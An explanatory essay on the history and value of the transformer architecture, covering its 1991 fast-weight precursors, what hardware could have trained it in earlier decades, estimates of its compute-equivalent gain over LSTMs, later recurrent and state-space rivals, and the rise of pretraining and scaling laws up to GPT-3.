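
Schmidhuber says that "Transformers with linearized self-attention" first appeared in March 1991, apart from normalization, under the name fast weight programmers. In these systems, one network, trained in the ordinary way, rewrites the weights of a second network as the input comes in, and those weights act as a short-term memory.

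Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the mathematics. For each input, the first network produces two vectors, now called a key *k* and a value *v*. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and adds the resulting grid to the memory *W*. To read the memory, the system multiplies *W* by a query *q*. Attention without the softmax gives exactly the same result, because the order of multiplication does not matter:

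$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{T}\Big)q=Wq$$

Both routes give the same output in the river bank example. Without the softmax and the scaling, attention's output for "bank" is 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) = (40, 20). The fast weight route first builds the memory by addition, which gives the rows (10, 20, 0, 10) and (10, 0, 10, 0). Taking the dot product of each row with the query (2, 1, 0, 0) then gives 40 and 20.

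The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. But a fixed-size memory fills up. With keys of 64 numbers, Schlag and colleagues found that retrieval errors began at about 60 stored pairs, while softmax attention handled several hundred. On English-to-German translation, a linear transformer scored 26.8 BLEU and a standard one 27.7. On Wikipedia text, the linear model's perplexity was 33.0 and the standard model's was 29.6. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) When the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next, the linear model's perplexity rose above 260, and removing the normalization raised it above 1,600. An updated rule that corrects old entries before adding new ones lowered the perplexity to 29.4, but that rule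 was not part of the 1991 design.

The narrow claim is right, but it concerns only one operation. The 1991 version had no softmax, separate query, multiple heads, position patterns or deep stack of layers with skip connections. The equivalence also holds only if the network applies no further function to the memory after each update. Memories built from the same kind of product go back to 1961, but their designers fixed in advance what to store, whereas the 1991 networks learned it.

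*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with showing the link in 2016, before the transformer. The transformer paper cites Bahdanau but not the 1991 work, so attention probably developed through translation research independently of that work. The 1991 work described a close relative of attention 23 years before Bahdanau's paper. This barely changes when the idea could have become useful, since by Schmidhuber's own estimate computers in the early 1990s were about a million times slower per dollar than today's.

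### Could someone have reasoned their way to it?

In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, gwern sketches an imaginary history in which each step fixes a weakness of the one before. It begins with tables of how often short word sequences occur. These fail on sequences that never appeared in the training text, so the next model gives similar words similar vectors. Convolution then applies the same pattern across the whole text, but information from distant words has to pass through many layers. A layer that mixes all positions at once, using fixed weights, solves that problem. The next models make those weights depend on nearby words, and finally on how well any two words match, which leads to self-attention. Positional encodings and multiple heads follow easily.

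gwern offers this as a teaching device and says that the real transformer came from "a huge amount of trial-and-error". The sketch also calls the step to queries, keys and values the trickiest one. Some of the stepping stones are younger than the destination: the best-known network with fixed mixing weights, MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021. People found it by asking how much of the transformer they could take away.

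Researchers actually reached the hard step through work on translation. Translators had long needed to know which source word goes with which target word, and Bahdanau made that matching something a network could learn. A group working only on predicting the next word might have taken considerably longer to think of it. The reconstruction shows that no step needed mathematics unknown in 1991. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have chosen those steps, since researchers could have tried many other plausible repairs at each one.

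### Transformers on old hardware

Two hobbyists have trained very small transformers on old computers. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll used a PDP-11, a common laboratory machine of the 1970s, to train a network with one layer, one head and 1,216 parameters to reverse a sequence of eight digits. The first version, written in Fortran, needed 1,500 training steps, or an estimated six and a half hours. Using separate step sizes for different groups of weights cut this to 600 steps and two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, with whole-number arithmetic and a lookup table for the exponentials, cut training to 350 steps and five and a half minutes. This version used 19 kilobytes of memory.

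In *MacMind*, SeanFDZ trained a network of the same size on a Macintosh SE/30 using HyperTalk, a 1987 scripting language for interactive card stacks. The network learned another fixed rearrangement of eight digits in about 1,000 steps, which took a night.

Both projects show that the procedure fits on such machines. They are weaker evidence that it would have been useful there, because in both tasks the right place to look depends only on position. The point of attention is to compute mixing weights from content, but a fixed table of weights could handle either task. The computations were also tiny. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the PDP-11 run took about 20 million operations. The base transformer of 2017 took about 10¹⁸, or 50 billion times as many.

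### What was missing in 1991, 2007 and 2014

That figure of 10¹⁸ comes from 65 million parameters and 2.5 billion pairs of source and target tokens, each pair passing through the whole network once. It is about a third of the figure in the paper, since the chips did not run at full speed. At the speeds assumed earlier for AlexNet, the same run would have taken:

| Machine | Time to train the base transformer |
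|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 130,000 years |
| Cray-2, 1985 | 30 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 4 months |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 3 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 12 days |
| Eight P100 chips, 2017 | 12 hours |

A researcher with the complete design in 1991 could have done almost nothing with it. Some translated text existed, and MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* mentions IBM's Candide, a statistical translation system that learned from the records of the Canadian parliament. But a Sun workstation could have trained a network of only 10,000 parameters on about a million tokens in three days, which is too few parameters to give each word of a modest vocabulary even two numbers. Word-count tables would have worked better. The transformer's lead over the LSTM also seems to grow with compute, so at that size it might have looked like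 a needlessly complicated alternative.

The year 2007 is more interesting because programmable graphics cards had just gone on sale, and the web and international bodies were producing plenty of translated text. The first cards were perhaps a fifth as fast as a GTX 580, so two of them would have needed about two months to train the model. By 2010, two newer cards could have finished in under two weeks. The base transformer's French score of 38.1 is almost five points above Moses's 2014 score on the same test sentences, although the two papers may have computed BLEU slightly differently. Translation already had agreed tests and commercial users, so people would have noticed the improvement.

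Many of the ideas the transformer depends on were still missing in 2007. Good methods for setting starting weights came in 2010, Adam and attention in 2014, skip connections in 2015 and layer normalization in 2016. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco had proposed translating with a pair of networks in 1997, but the approach did not work well until 2014. There was no convenient software either, so somebody would have had to program every backward pass for the graphics card by hand. A group given the full design and training methods in 2007 might have had transformer translation by 2010 or 2011, six or seven years early. A group given only the attention formula would probably have attached it to a recurrent network, as Bahdanau did, and saved two or three years at most.

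MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency, not ideas, held AI back for most of its history. It estimates that training a model like Claude Opus would have cost $12 billion on the leading supercomputer of 2012, compared with $105 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* similarly estimates that 16 million of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, at a cost of about $5 billion, could have done 10²⁶ operations in three months. Both calculations leave out algorithms, so they cannot show that algorithms were plentiful. For the years just before 2017, they suggest that algorithms were scarce, because the hardware could have trained a transformer far larger than the first one, but nobody had invented the transformer yet.

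By the end of 2014, almost everything needed to build the transformer was available. Attention, Adam, dropout and rectified units all existed, and skip connections arrived within a year. The Nvidia K40, a chip of that period, ran at about two-fifths of the P100's speed by the transformer paper's figures, so eight of them would have trained the base model in about 31 hours. The main obstacle was that nearly everyone treated attention as a supplement to recurrence. Someone who questioned that in 2015 could have built the transformer one or two years early. If the Google team had never tried it, self-attention for translation would probably still have appeared within a year or so, because Facebook's convolutional system was already close.

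## How much the transformer was worth

The benefit of building a transformer several years early would have depended on how much better it was than existing networks. Researchers have expressed that advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, with estimates from about 7 to several hundred. The estimates vary so widely mainly because researchers compared the transformer with different architectures and at different amounts of compute.

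### The translation systems it replaced

Hernandez and Brown made one of the earliest estimates of how much compute the transformer saved. They started from the LSTM translation system that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published in 2014, which took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The base transformer reached the same quality in English to French about a fifth of the way through its training, after 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 61 times less. But the 2014 system had no attention, so the factor of 61 includes the gains from adding attention to recurrent networks, along with three years of other improvements. Google's 2016 LSTM system did have attention, and the big transformer matched it with 9 times less compute.

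In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50, based on the training compute given in the transformer paper. Both ends of that range come from comparing the transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks whose predictions are averaged. The ensemble took eight times as much compute to train as one network and scored only about one point higher, so comparing the transformer with a single convolutional network gives much smaller ratios.

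| Transformer | Compared with | Language pair | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, a fifth of its run | LSTM without attention, 2014 | English–French | 61 |
| Big, two-thirds of its run | Google's LSTM with attention, 2016 | English–French | 9 |
| Base | Combined convolutional networks, 2017 | English–German | 23 |
| Big | Combined convolutional networks, 2017 | English–French | 52 |
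| Base | Single convolutional network, 2017 | English–German | 2.9 |
| Big | Single convolutional network, 2017 | English–French | 6.5 |

The last two ratios are minimums, because the transformer also translated better than the single networks. Facebook's convolutional network was the best alternative available in June 2017, so those rows probably come closest to what the transformer itself added. The figure of 61 better measures how far translation had come since 2014.

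### A formula fitted to 230 models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues collected the sizes, training data and test scores of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, 103 of them transformers. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its amount of training data and its year. To isolate the transformer's effect, they included one extra constant that multiplies the loss of every transformer.

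In the best fit, a transformer's loss is 4.6 percent lower than that of another network with the same size, data and year. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The gain is so large because doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 1.6 percent in the fitted formula, so it takes nearly three doublings to make up 4.6 percent. By this estimate, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

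The gain hardly changes with the budget in this analysis, rising from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. But that follows from the formula, which gives transformers a constant advantage and doesn't allow their loss to fall faster than that of other networks. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the slopes could differ or change over time, and these predicted the scores of left-out models almost as well. The published scores are too noisy to distinguish between these versions and the original. The analysis also didn't control for how much preceding text each model could use, though transformers probably have a larger advantage with more than 1,000 tokens.

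*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with better methods collect less data because they can lead the field without more, small datasets appear to do surprisingly well. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress over time. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the errors are reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent in a moderate version of the first case and 16.5 percent in a moderate version of the second.

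Controlled experiments suggest that the first error is the main concern. The exponent for how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but only about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this difference means that Ho and colleagues overstated the overall rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls that a first-pass figure, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

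Whitfill's note doesn't discuss the transformer, but the estimate of 7.2 depends on the same shallow slopes. With the compute exponent of 0.093 that a later experiment found for transformers, a loss 4.6 percent lower would be worth a factor of only about 1.7. A fit with steeper slopes would also change the 4.6 percent, so 1.7 isn't a corrected estimate. But it suggests that the interval of 3.3 to 45.7 is too narrow, because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the formula itself.

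### Small networks trained side by side

Gundlach and colleagues avoided these problems with a direct experiment. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each kind of network. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from the measured losses and drew a curve for each kind of network through the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

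The gap between the curves widened as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to budgets typical of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. At 2023 budgets, around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is 352 times, even for a transformer trained with the somewhat wasteful split of compute between parameters and data recommended in 2020.

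They also trained a "retro" transformer, with four components changed back to approximately their 2017 form. Its loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. So the gap widens because of the switch from LSTM to transformer, and the refinements since 2017 mostly add a fixed factor of improvement. Sanderson and colleagues had already classified the transformer as an advance that helps mainly at high compute, but they relied on argument and did not train an LSTM for comparison.

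(Anyone comparing these papers may stumble over one detail. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 to the transformer. That seems to be the 61 of Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues quote before they give their own estimate of 7.2.)

### Two curves with different slopes

The fitted curves are simple enough to work through by hand. If *C* is the training compute in FLOP, the loss above the minimum is

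$$\text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067}\qquad\qquad \text{transformer: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The transformer starts from a higher number but falls faster. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP ends up 3.36 above the minimum. A transformer gets there with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the gain is about 7. With a hundred times the compute, the LSTM gets down to 2.47. The transformer needs 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for that, and the gain has grown to 26. In general, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the gain by 1.9. (The published coefficients are rounded, so results calculated from them differ a little from the paper's own.)

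With curves like these, "the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP" is ambiguous. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP using 26 times less compute, but an LSTM would need 91 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. The extrapolated figures of 77 and 352 appear to be of the second, larger kind, which measures how much more compute we would need without the transformer.

The next table shows the losses that the two curves predict for a month of training on different machines. These losses include the 1.9 that no model can remove. The last column gives the smaller kind of gain.

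| Machine | Compute in a month (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 8.3 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Fast desktop computer, 2002 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Two graphics cards, 2007 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 | 3.8 | 21 |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 | 3.6 | 34 |
| Eight P100 chips, 2017 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.8 | 3.1 | 81 |

The LSTM would have been the better choice on a 1989 workstation. The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, but this is only a hint because it lies far below the range of the experiments. On a 2002 desktop computer, the transformer would have had a fivefold advantage, which is useful, but a few years of cheaper hardware would have brought as much anyway.

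By 2007 a month-long run would have shown a large advantage. But researchers usually choose between designs using short tests, and an overnight run on the same two cards would have shown only about a sevenfold gain. The modern transformer in this comparison also benefits from years of refinement that an early inventor wouldn't have had. So an early transformer would have looked modestly better than the LSTM in the tests people could run, and it would have been harder to program. Finding out whether it was worth a hundred times the compute would have required fitting curves like these, which was not yet common. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about current research: a method can look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments and still be better at scale.

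Image recognition shows a related effect. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halved about every three weeks. Any single figure for progress therefore depends on the chosen target.

Scale dependence can also make progress seem to continue when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers of identical design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Part of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas in the 2024 statistics may therefore have been the transformer, introduced in 2017, trained with more and more compute.

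### How far to trust the curves

The experiments ran for three days on eight chips, and the compute budgets of 2023 are about 100,000 times larger than that of the largest run. Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train (at six operations per parameter per token), while the LSTM's fitted curve gets within 2.5 of the minimum only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The measurement of 7.9 is much more reliable.

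Small errors in the slopes matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM at 2023 budgets. This is the product of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for dividing compute better between parameters and data, and 2.6 for later refinements. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. Changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient fixed gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is too harsh because it also changes the losses they measured.

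An earlier version of the study found a larger total gain, which Epoch AI quoted as more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The lower budget in the current version explains perhaps a factor of two of the difference. The remaining factor of three must come from changes in the experiments and fits, and is about what one should expect from a result this sensitive. The two versions agree well at small scale. The earlier one gave 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the current curves give 6.2 and 23.

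The comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. All the LSTMs had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at every size they tried, but the translation systems of 2016 had many layers and far more parameters, and a single layer may not be the best choice at that scale. During training, the error signal went back only 32 tokens, which limits what an LSTM can learn about distant words. On the other hand, the texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably held the transformer back. Tuning also mattered, since switching off dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Thousands of people have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the same effort might have improved the LSTM's curve.

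Other studies have had mixed results. One on speech found that loss falls more steeply for transformers than for LSTMs, as it did here, but studies of translation and other tasks found that the architecture hardly changed the slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the new result as conclusive proof that progress has favoured large budgets. It offers an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so progress would stop if budgets stopped growing. "Conclusive" seems too strong for a result from networks of under 30 million parameters. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

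The widening gap is fairly credible, because it appears within or close to the measured range and matches the experience of people who tried to scale LSTMs. A gain of between 10 and 100 at 2017 budgets also fits the translation results, if the comparison is with an LSTM without attention. The figure of 352 is much more speculative, and it compares the transformer with a network that nobody would still have been using in 2023.

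### What would have happened without it

In an online debate in 2021, gwern argued that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent ten million dollars on a recurrent version of GPT-3, found that it didn't work, and stopped. Recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million parameters would have remained the norm, and other companies would not have built the large models they built in response to GPT-3. Gwern thought this was already evident, because no one had found a recurrent network that scaled as well as transformers.

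Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that transformers were a big deal but thought this was a bad guess about what would have happened without them. The outcome depends on what other researchers would have done instead, which nobody can observe. LSTMs with soft attention were already popular by 2017, so it also depends on whether the imagined world lacks attention itself or only the idea of applying it within a single text. Christiano described the transformer as the result of removing the LSTM from the LSTM with attention, which makes it a rather small step for others to have missed.

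This seems right. After 2017 most of the people who might have improved recurrent networks were working on transformers, so the lack of a good recurrent rival in those years is weak evidence that none was possible. But the fitted curves do support gwern on a narrower point. If the curves hold at that scale, an LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have done no better than a transformer trained with 3.5 × 10²⁰, which is probably less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A GPT-3 built as a plain LSTM would have been expensive and disappointing. The comparison uses an LSTM without attention, however, and none of these studies measured how an LSTM with attention scales.

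Christiano also doubted that graphs of progress jump when transformers arrive, though he admitted that there were few good graphs to look at. Another participant in the debate pointed to Penn Treebank, a standard test of next-word prediction, on which results improved at roughly the same rate from 2014 until the first transformers appeared in 2017 and 2018. This is limited evidence, because Penn Treebank contains only about a million words of training text and the transformer's advantage is smallest in small training runs. gwern also objected that one can learn little about what the models can do from a smooth line on such a test. Christiano took the translation results to show that the transformer had brought a gain of 10 to 100 times, which he found surprising and counted as evidence against his view that progress is mostly gradual.

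The statistics of Ho and colleagues partly support both sides. They tested for a change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced one only in 2017, with faster progress afterward, but they had too little data to be confident about it. When they compared a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 transformer, they attributed 79 percent of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and only about 21 percent to better methods. But people built larger models partly because transformers made the extra parameters worthwhile, so Ho and colleagues warn that their estimate may understate the transformer's value.

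### The rivals that came later

Later attempts to do without transformers are the closest thing to a test of this dispute. They have gone better than gwern's account would suggest, although the researchers behind them could already learn from transformers.

There is a way to train a recurrent network without working through the text one word at a time. In an LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the network's output at the previous step, so no step can begin before the last one ends. If the gates depend only on the current input, the memory follows a simpler rule,

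$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where all the *a*'s and *b*'s can be computed at once. Two steps of this kind combine into one of the same form, since applying the rule twice gives *a*₂*a*₁*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). A chip can therefore combine steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds.

James Bradbury and colleagues at Salesforce published a recurrent network with gates of this kind in November 2016, seven months before the transformer paper, and reported that it ran up to 16 times faster than an LSTM. Others described similar designs in 2017. In 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio simplified the LSTM in the same way, and their version did about as well as a transformer on a small test with Shakespeare's text. The test was too small to show how the design would scale.

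State-space models are similar but come from control theory, where engineers describe a system by a hidden state that changes by a linear rule. Early versions used the same rule at every step, which made them fast but poor at picking out particular words. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which the rule depends on the current token, so the network can keep some information and discard the rest. They reported that a Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on common language tests.

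Sepp Hochreiter's group revised the LSTM in 2024. Their xLSTM replaces the single number in each memory cell with a grid of numbers that stores keys and values, much as the fast weight networks of 1991 did. In most of its layers, it also drops the connections that prevented parallel training. With up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted text slightly better than transformers of the same size trained on the same data. A version with seven billion parameters followed in 2025. An LSTM descendant can therefore use at least a thousand times more compute than the LSTMs of 2017 received, which is unexpected given gwern's argument.

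Their fixed-size memories still make all these networks worse than attention at retrieving an exact detail from a long text, so developers usually combine them with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses a recurrent layer for three of every four layers and full attention for the fourth, and Qwen3.5 did the same in 2026. Their recurrent layers build on the rule that Schlag and colleagues proposed in 2021 for correcting old entries in a fast weight memory. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. The Chinese company MiniMax, however, released a hybrid that mostly used linear attention in January 2025 but returned to full attention that autumn, because linear attention did worse on problems that take many steps of reasoning.

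These hybrids need much less computation to process long texts, which is the main reason companies build them. They are weaker evidence about the value of attention, since nearly all the large ones still use some.

The case that the transformer was replaceable is much stronger for images. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues took ResNet-50, the residual network of 2015, and modernized it step by step. Training it the way people trained vision transformers raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1 to 78.8 percent without any change to the network. Changes to the network then raised it to 82 percent, slightly more than a transformer of similar size. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labeled images, and they matched vision transformers with similar compute budgets. On this evidence the transformer's compute-equivalent gain for images is close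 to 1, and part of its apparent advantage came from the way people trained it.

The same caution applies to text. A 2021 experiment modernized a simple network design from 2003 that joins the vectors of the preceding words end to end. The updated network predicted the next word better than a transformer when both could use only a short stretch of text, but worse when distant words mattered.

Most of the rivals keep most of the transformer's layout, replacing only the attention step, and use its optimizers, training schedules and ways of splitting text into tokens. The transformer's success also gave researchers a performance target and made their budgets possible. Without that example, a design like Mamba might have taken longer than the six and a half years it did, or nobody might have tested it at a scale where it looked good.

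Without the Google team, the field would probably have relied on Facebook's convolutional network, or on a fast recurrent network plus attention, until somebody else tried self-attention. Translation would have taken roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute. Companies were roughly quadrupling their training budgets each year, so the loss would have been noticeable but temporary. gwern's outcome is more likely if the substitute also improved more slowly with scale, as the plain LSTM did. Each larger model would then have been a worse investment than the last, and somebody would have had to approve a run the size of GPT-3 on much weaker evidence that it would be worthwhile.

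## Pretraining on text and the decision to scale it up

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 90,000 times as many as Vaswani and colleagues reported for the base transformer of 2017. OpenAI trained it on one task, predicting the next token of ordinary text. Neural networks had been doing that on a small scale for about twenty years, so the open question is why nobody paid for a large run sooner.

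### How text supplies its own labels

ImageNet took two years of paid labeling, but training a model to predict the next word needs no labeling because the text already contains the answers. In "The cat is walking in the bedroom", the model predicts "cat" from "The", then "is" from "The cat". This seven-word sentence yields six training examples, and a library yields billions.

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. If the next token is "cat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If the model gave it 0.5, the loss is 0.69. An average loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10.

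A model can learn much of next-word prediction from grammar and common phrases. But it can't reliably complete "The capital of Hungary is" unless it has learned the capital, or "17 + 25 =" unless it has learned some arithmetic. Once it has learned the easy patterns, it can lower the loss further only by learning facts and skills like these. Pretraining makes use of this by first training the model on a large amount of unlabeled text. A small number of labeled examples then adapts it to a particular task.

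### A neural language model in 2003

Language models were still mostly tables of counts of word sequences, and no table could cover the 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network that learns a vector for each word. If "cat" and "dog" get similar vectors, and so do "bedroom" and "room", then training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable.

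Their largest experiment used 14 million words of Associated Press news. The network joined the vectors of the five preceding words, passed them through 60 hidden units and computed a probability for each of 17,964 words. Five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations by the usual rule. Combined with a table of three-word sequences, the network reached a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best table. This improvement took much more computation, because a table can look up the probability of a single word, while the network has to score the whole vocabulary first. That scoring took 99.7 percent of the network's computation.

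The idea did not depend on one group. Bengio had presented an earlier version in 2000, and Xu and Rudnicky independently proposed a simpler network for the same task that year. In 1996, Schmidhuber had used a network to compress text by predicting the next character.

### Pretraining with recurrent networks

These early models were meant to help speech recognition and translation systems choose between likely and unlikely sentences. Researchers later used next-word prediction to prepare a network for a different task. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le trained an LSTM either to predict the next word or to read a text and reproduce it, then used the resulting weights to initialize a text classifier. This classifier did better than one that started from random weights, and it set records on several datasets. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*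 (2016) extended the method to translation, using the weights of one language model to initialize the encoder and those of another to initialize the decoder.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they reported that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable, although the training used no sentiment labels. When they fixed that unit at a positive value, the network wrote positive reviews. The network had learned to detect sentiment because sentiment helps predict what a reviewer will write next.

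Two more results followed in early 2018. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT pretrained an LSTM on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. With 100 labeled examples, it classified text as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, took word vectors from the inner layers of LSTM language models, so the vector for "bank" depended on the sentence it appeared in. Adding these vectors to existing systems improved the best results on six language tasks.

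So pretraining on text worked well before anyone used a transformer for it. OpenAI's first GPT paper, from June 2018, allows a rough comparison of pretraining and the transformer. Its pretrained transformer averaged 74.7 points over a set of language tasks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average by 5.6 points, and skipping the pretraining lowered it by 14.8.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

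| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia |

All three are transformers that predict the next token, and the design changed little between them. GPT-1 still needed further training for each task. After that training, it set records on 9 of 12 tests.

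OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three upvotes, which was an easy way to have people select readable text. The model beat earlier systems on seven of eight tests of next-word prediction without training on any of them. It could also do tasks it hadn't been trained for, though often badly. If a user added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, it wrote a summary. It could translate some French into English, even though OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data.

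GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It answered every two-digit addition problem in one test correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half right. When people had to decide whether a short news article came from GPT-3 or a journalist, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

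### Forerunners of the scaling laws

OpenAI based its decision to build GPT-3 partly on its researchers' measurements of how the loss falls as models grow. People had been making such measurements for decades.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to know which of several networks deserved weeks of computer time at Bell Labs. The network that does best on 10,000 examples may not do best on 60,000, so a single small test can mislead. They assumed that with *n* training examples, the error on new examples and the error on the training examples approach the same limit *a* from opposite sides:

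$$E_{\text{test}}=a+\frac{b}{n^{\alpha}},\qquad E_{\text{train}}=a-\frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}$$

Half the sum of the two errors gives *a*. The difference is 2*b*/*n*^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a few small runs are enough to extend the line to larger *n*. Cortes and colleagues tried this on an enlarged version of LeCun's digit reader. From three small runs, they predicted that its error after training on 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. They then spent the three weeks on the full run, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

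In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and accuracy was still rising at the end. The broadest of these studies came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of graphics chip time to test translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data, once there was enough data to do better than guessing. For networks that predicted the next word, the exponent was about 0.066. Different recurrent designs moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. (They did not test transformers, whose slope does seem to be steeper than the LSTM's.)

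### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI, with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. If data and training time are not a constraint, their formula for a model with *N* parameters is

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 (a perplexity of 10) for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.60 (a perplexity of 5) for one the size of GPT-3. The number of layers and their width mattered very little as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same.

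"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and some of the same people worked on both. GPT-3 had limited data and training time, so its loss did not get down to 1.60. But in the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI reported that the related trend of loss against compute had continued for another factor of 100 in compute, with only small deviations.

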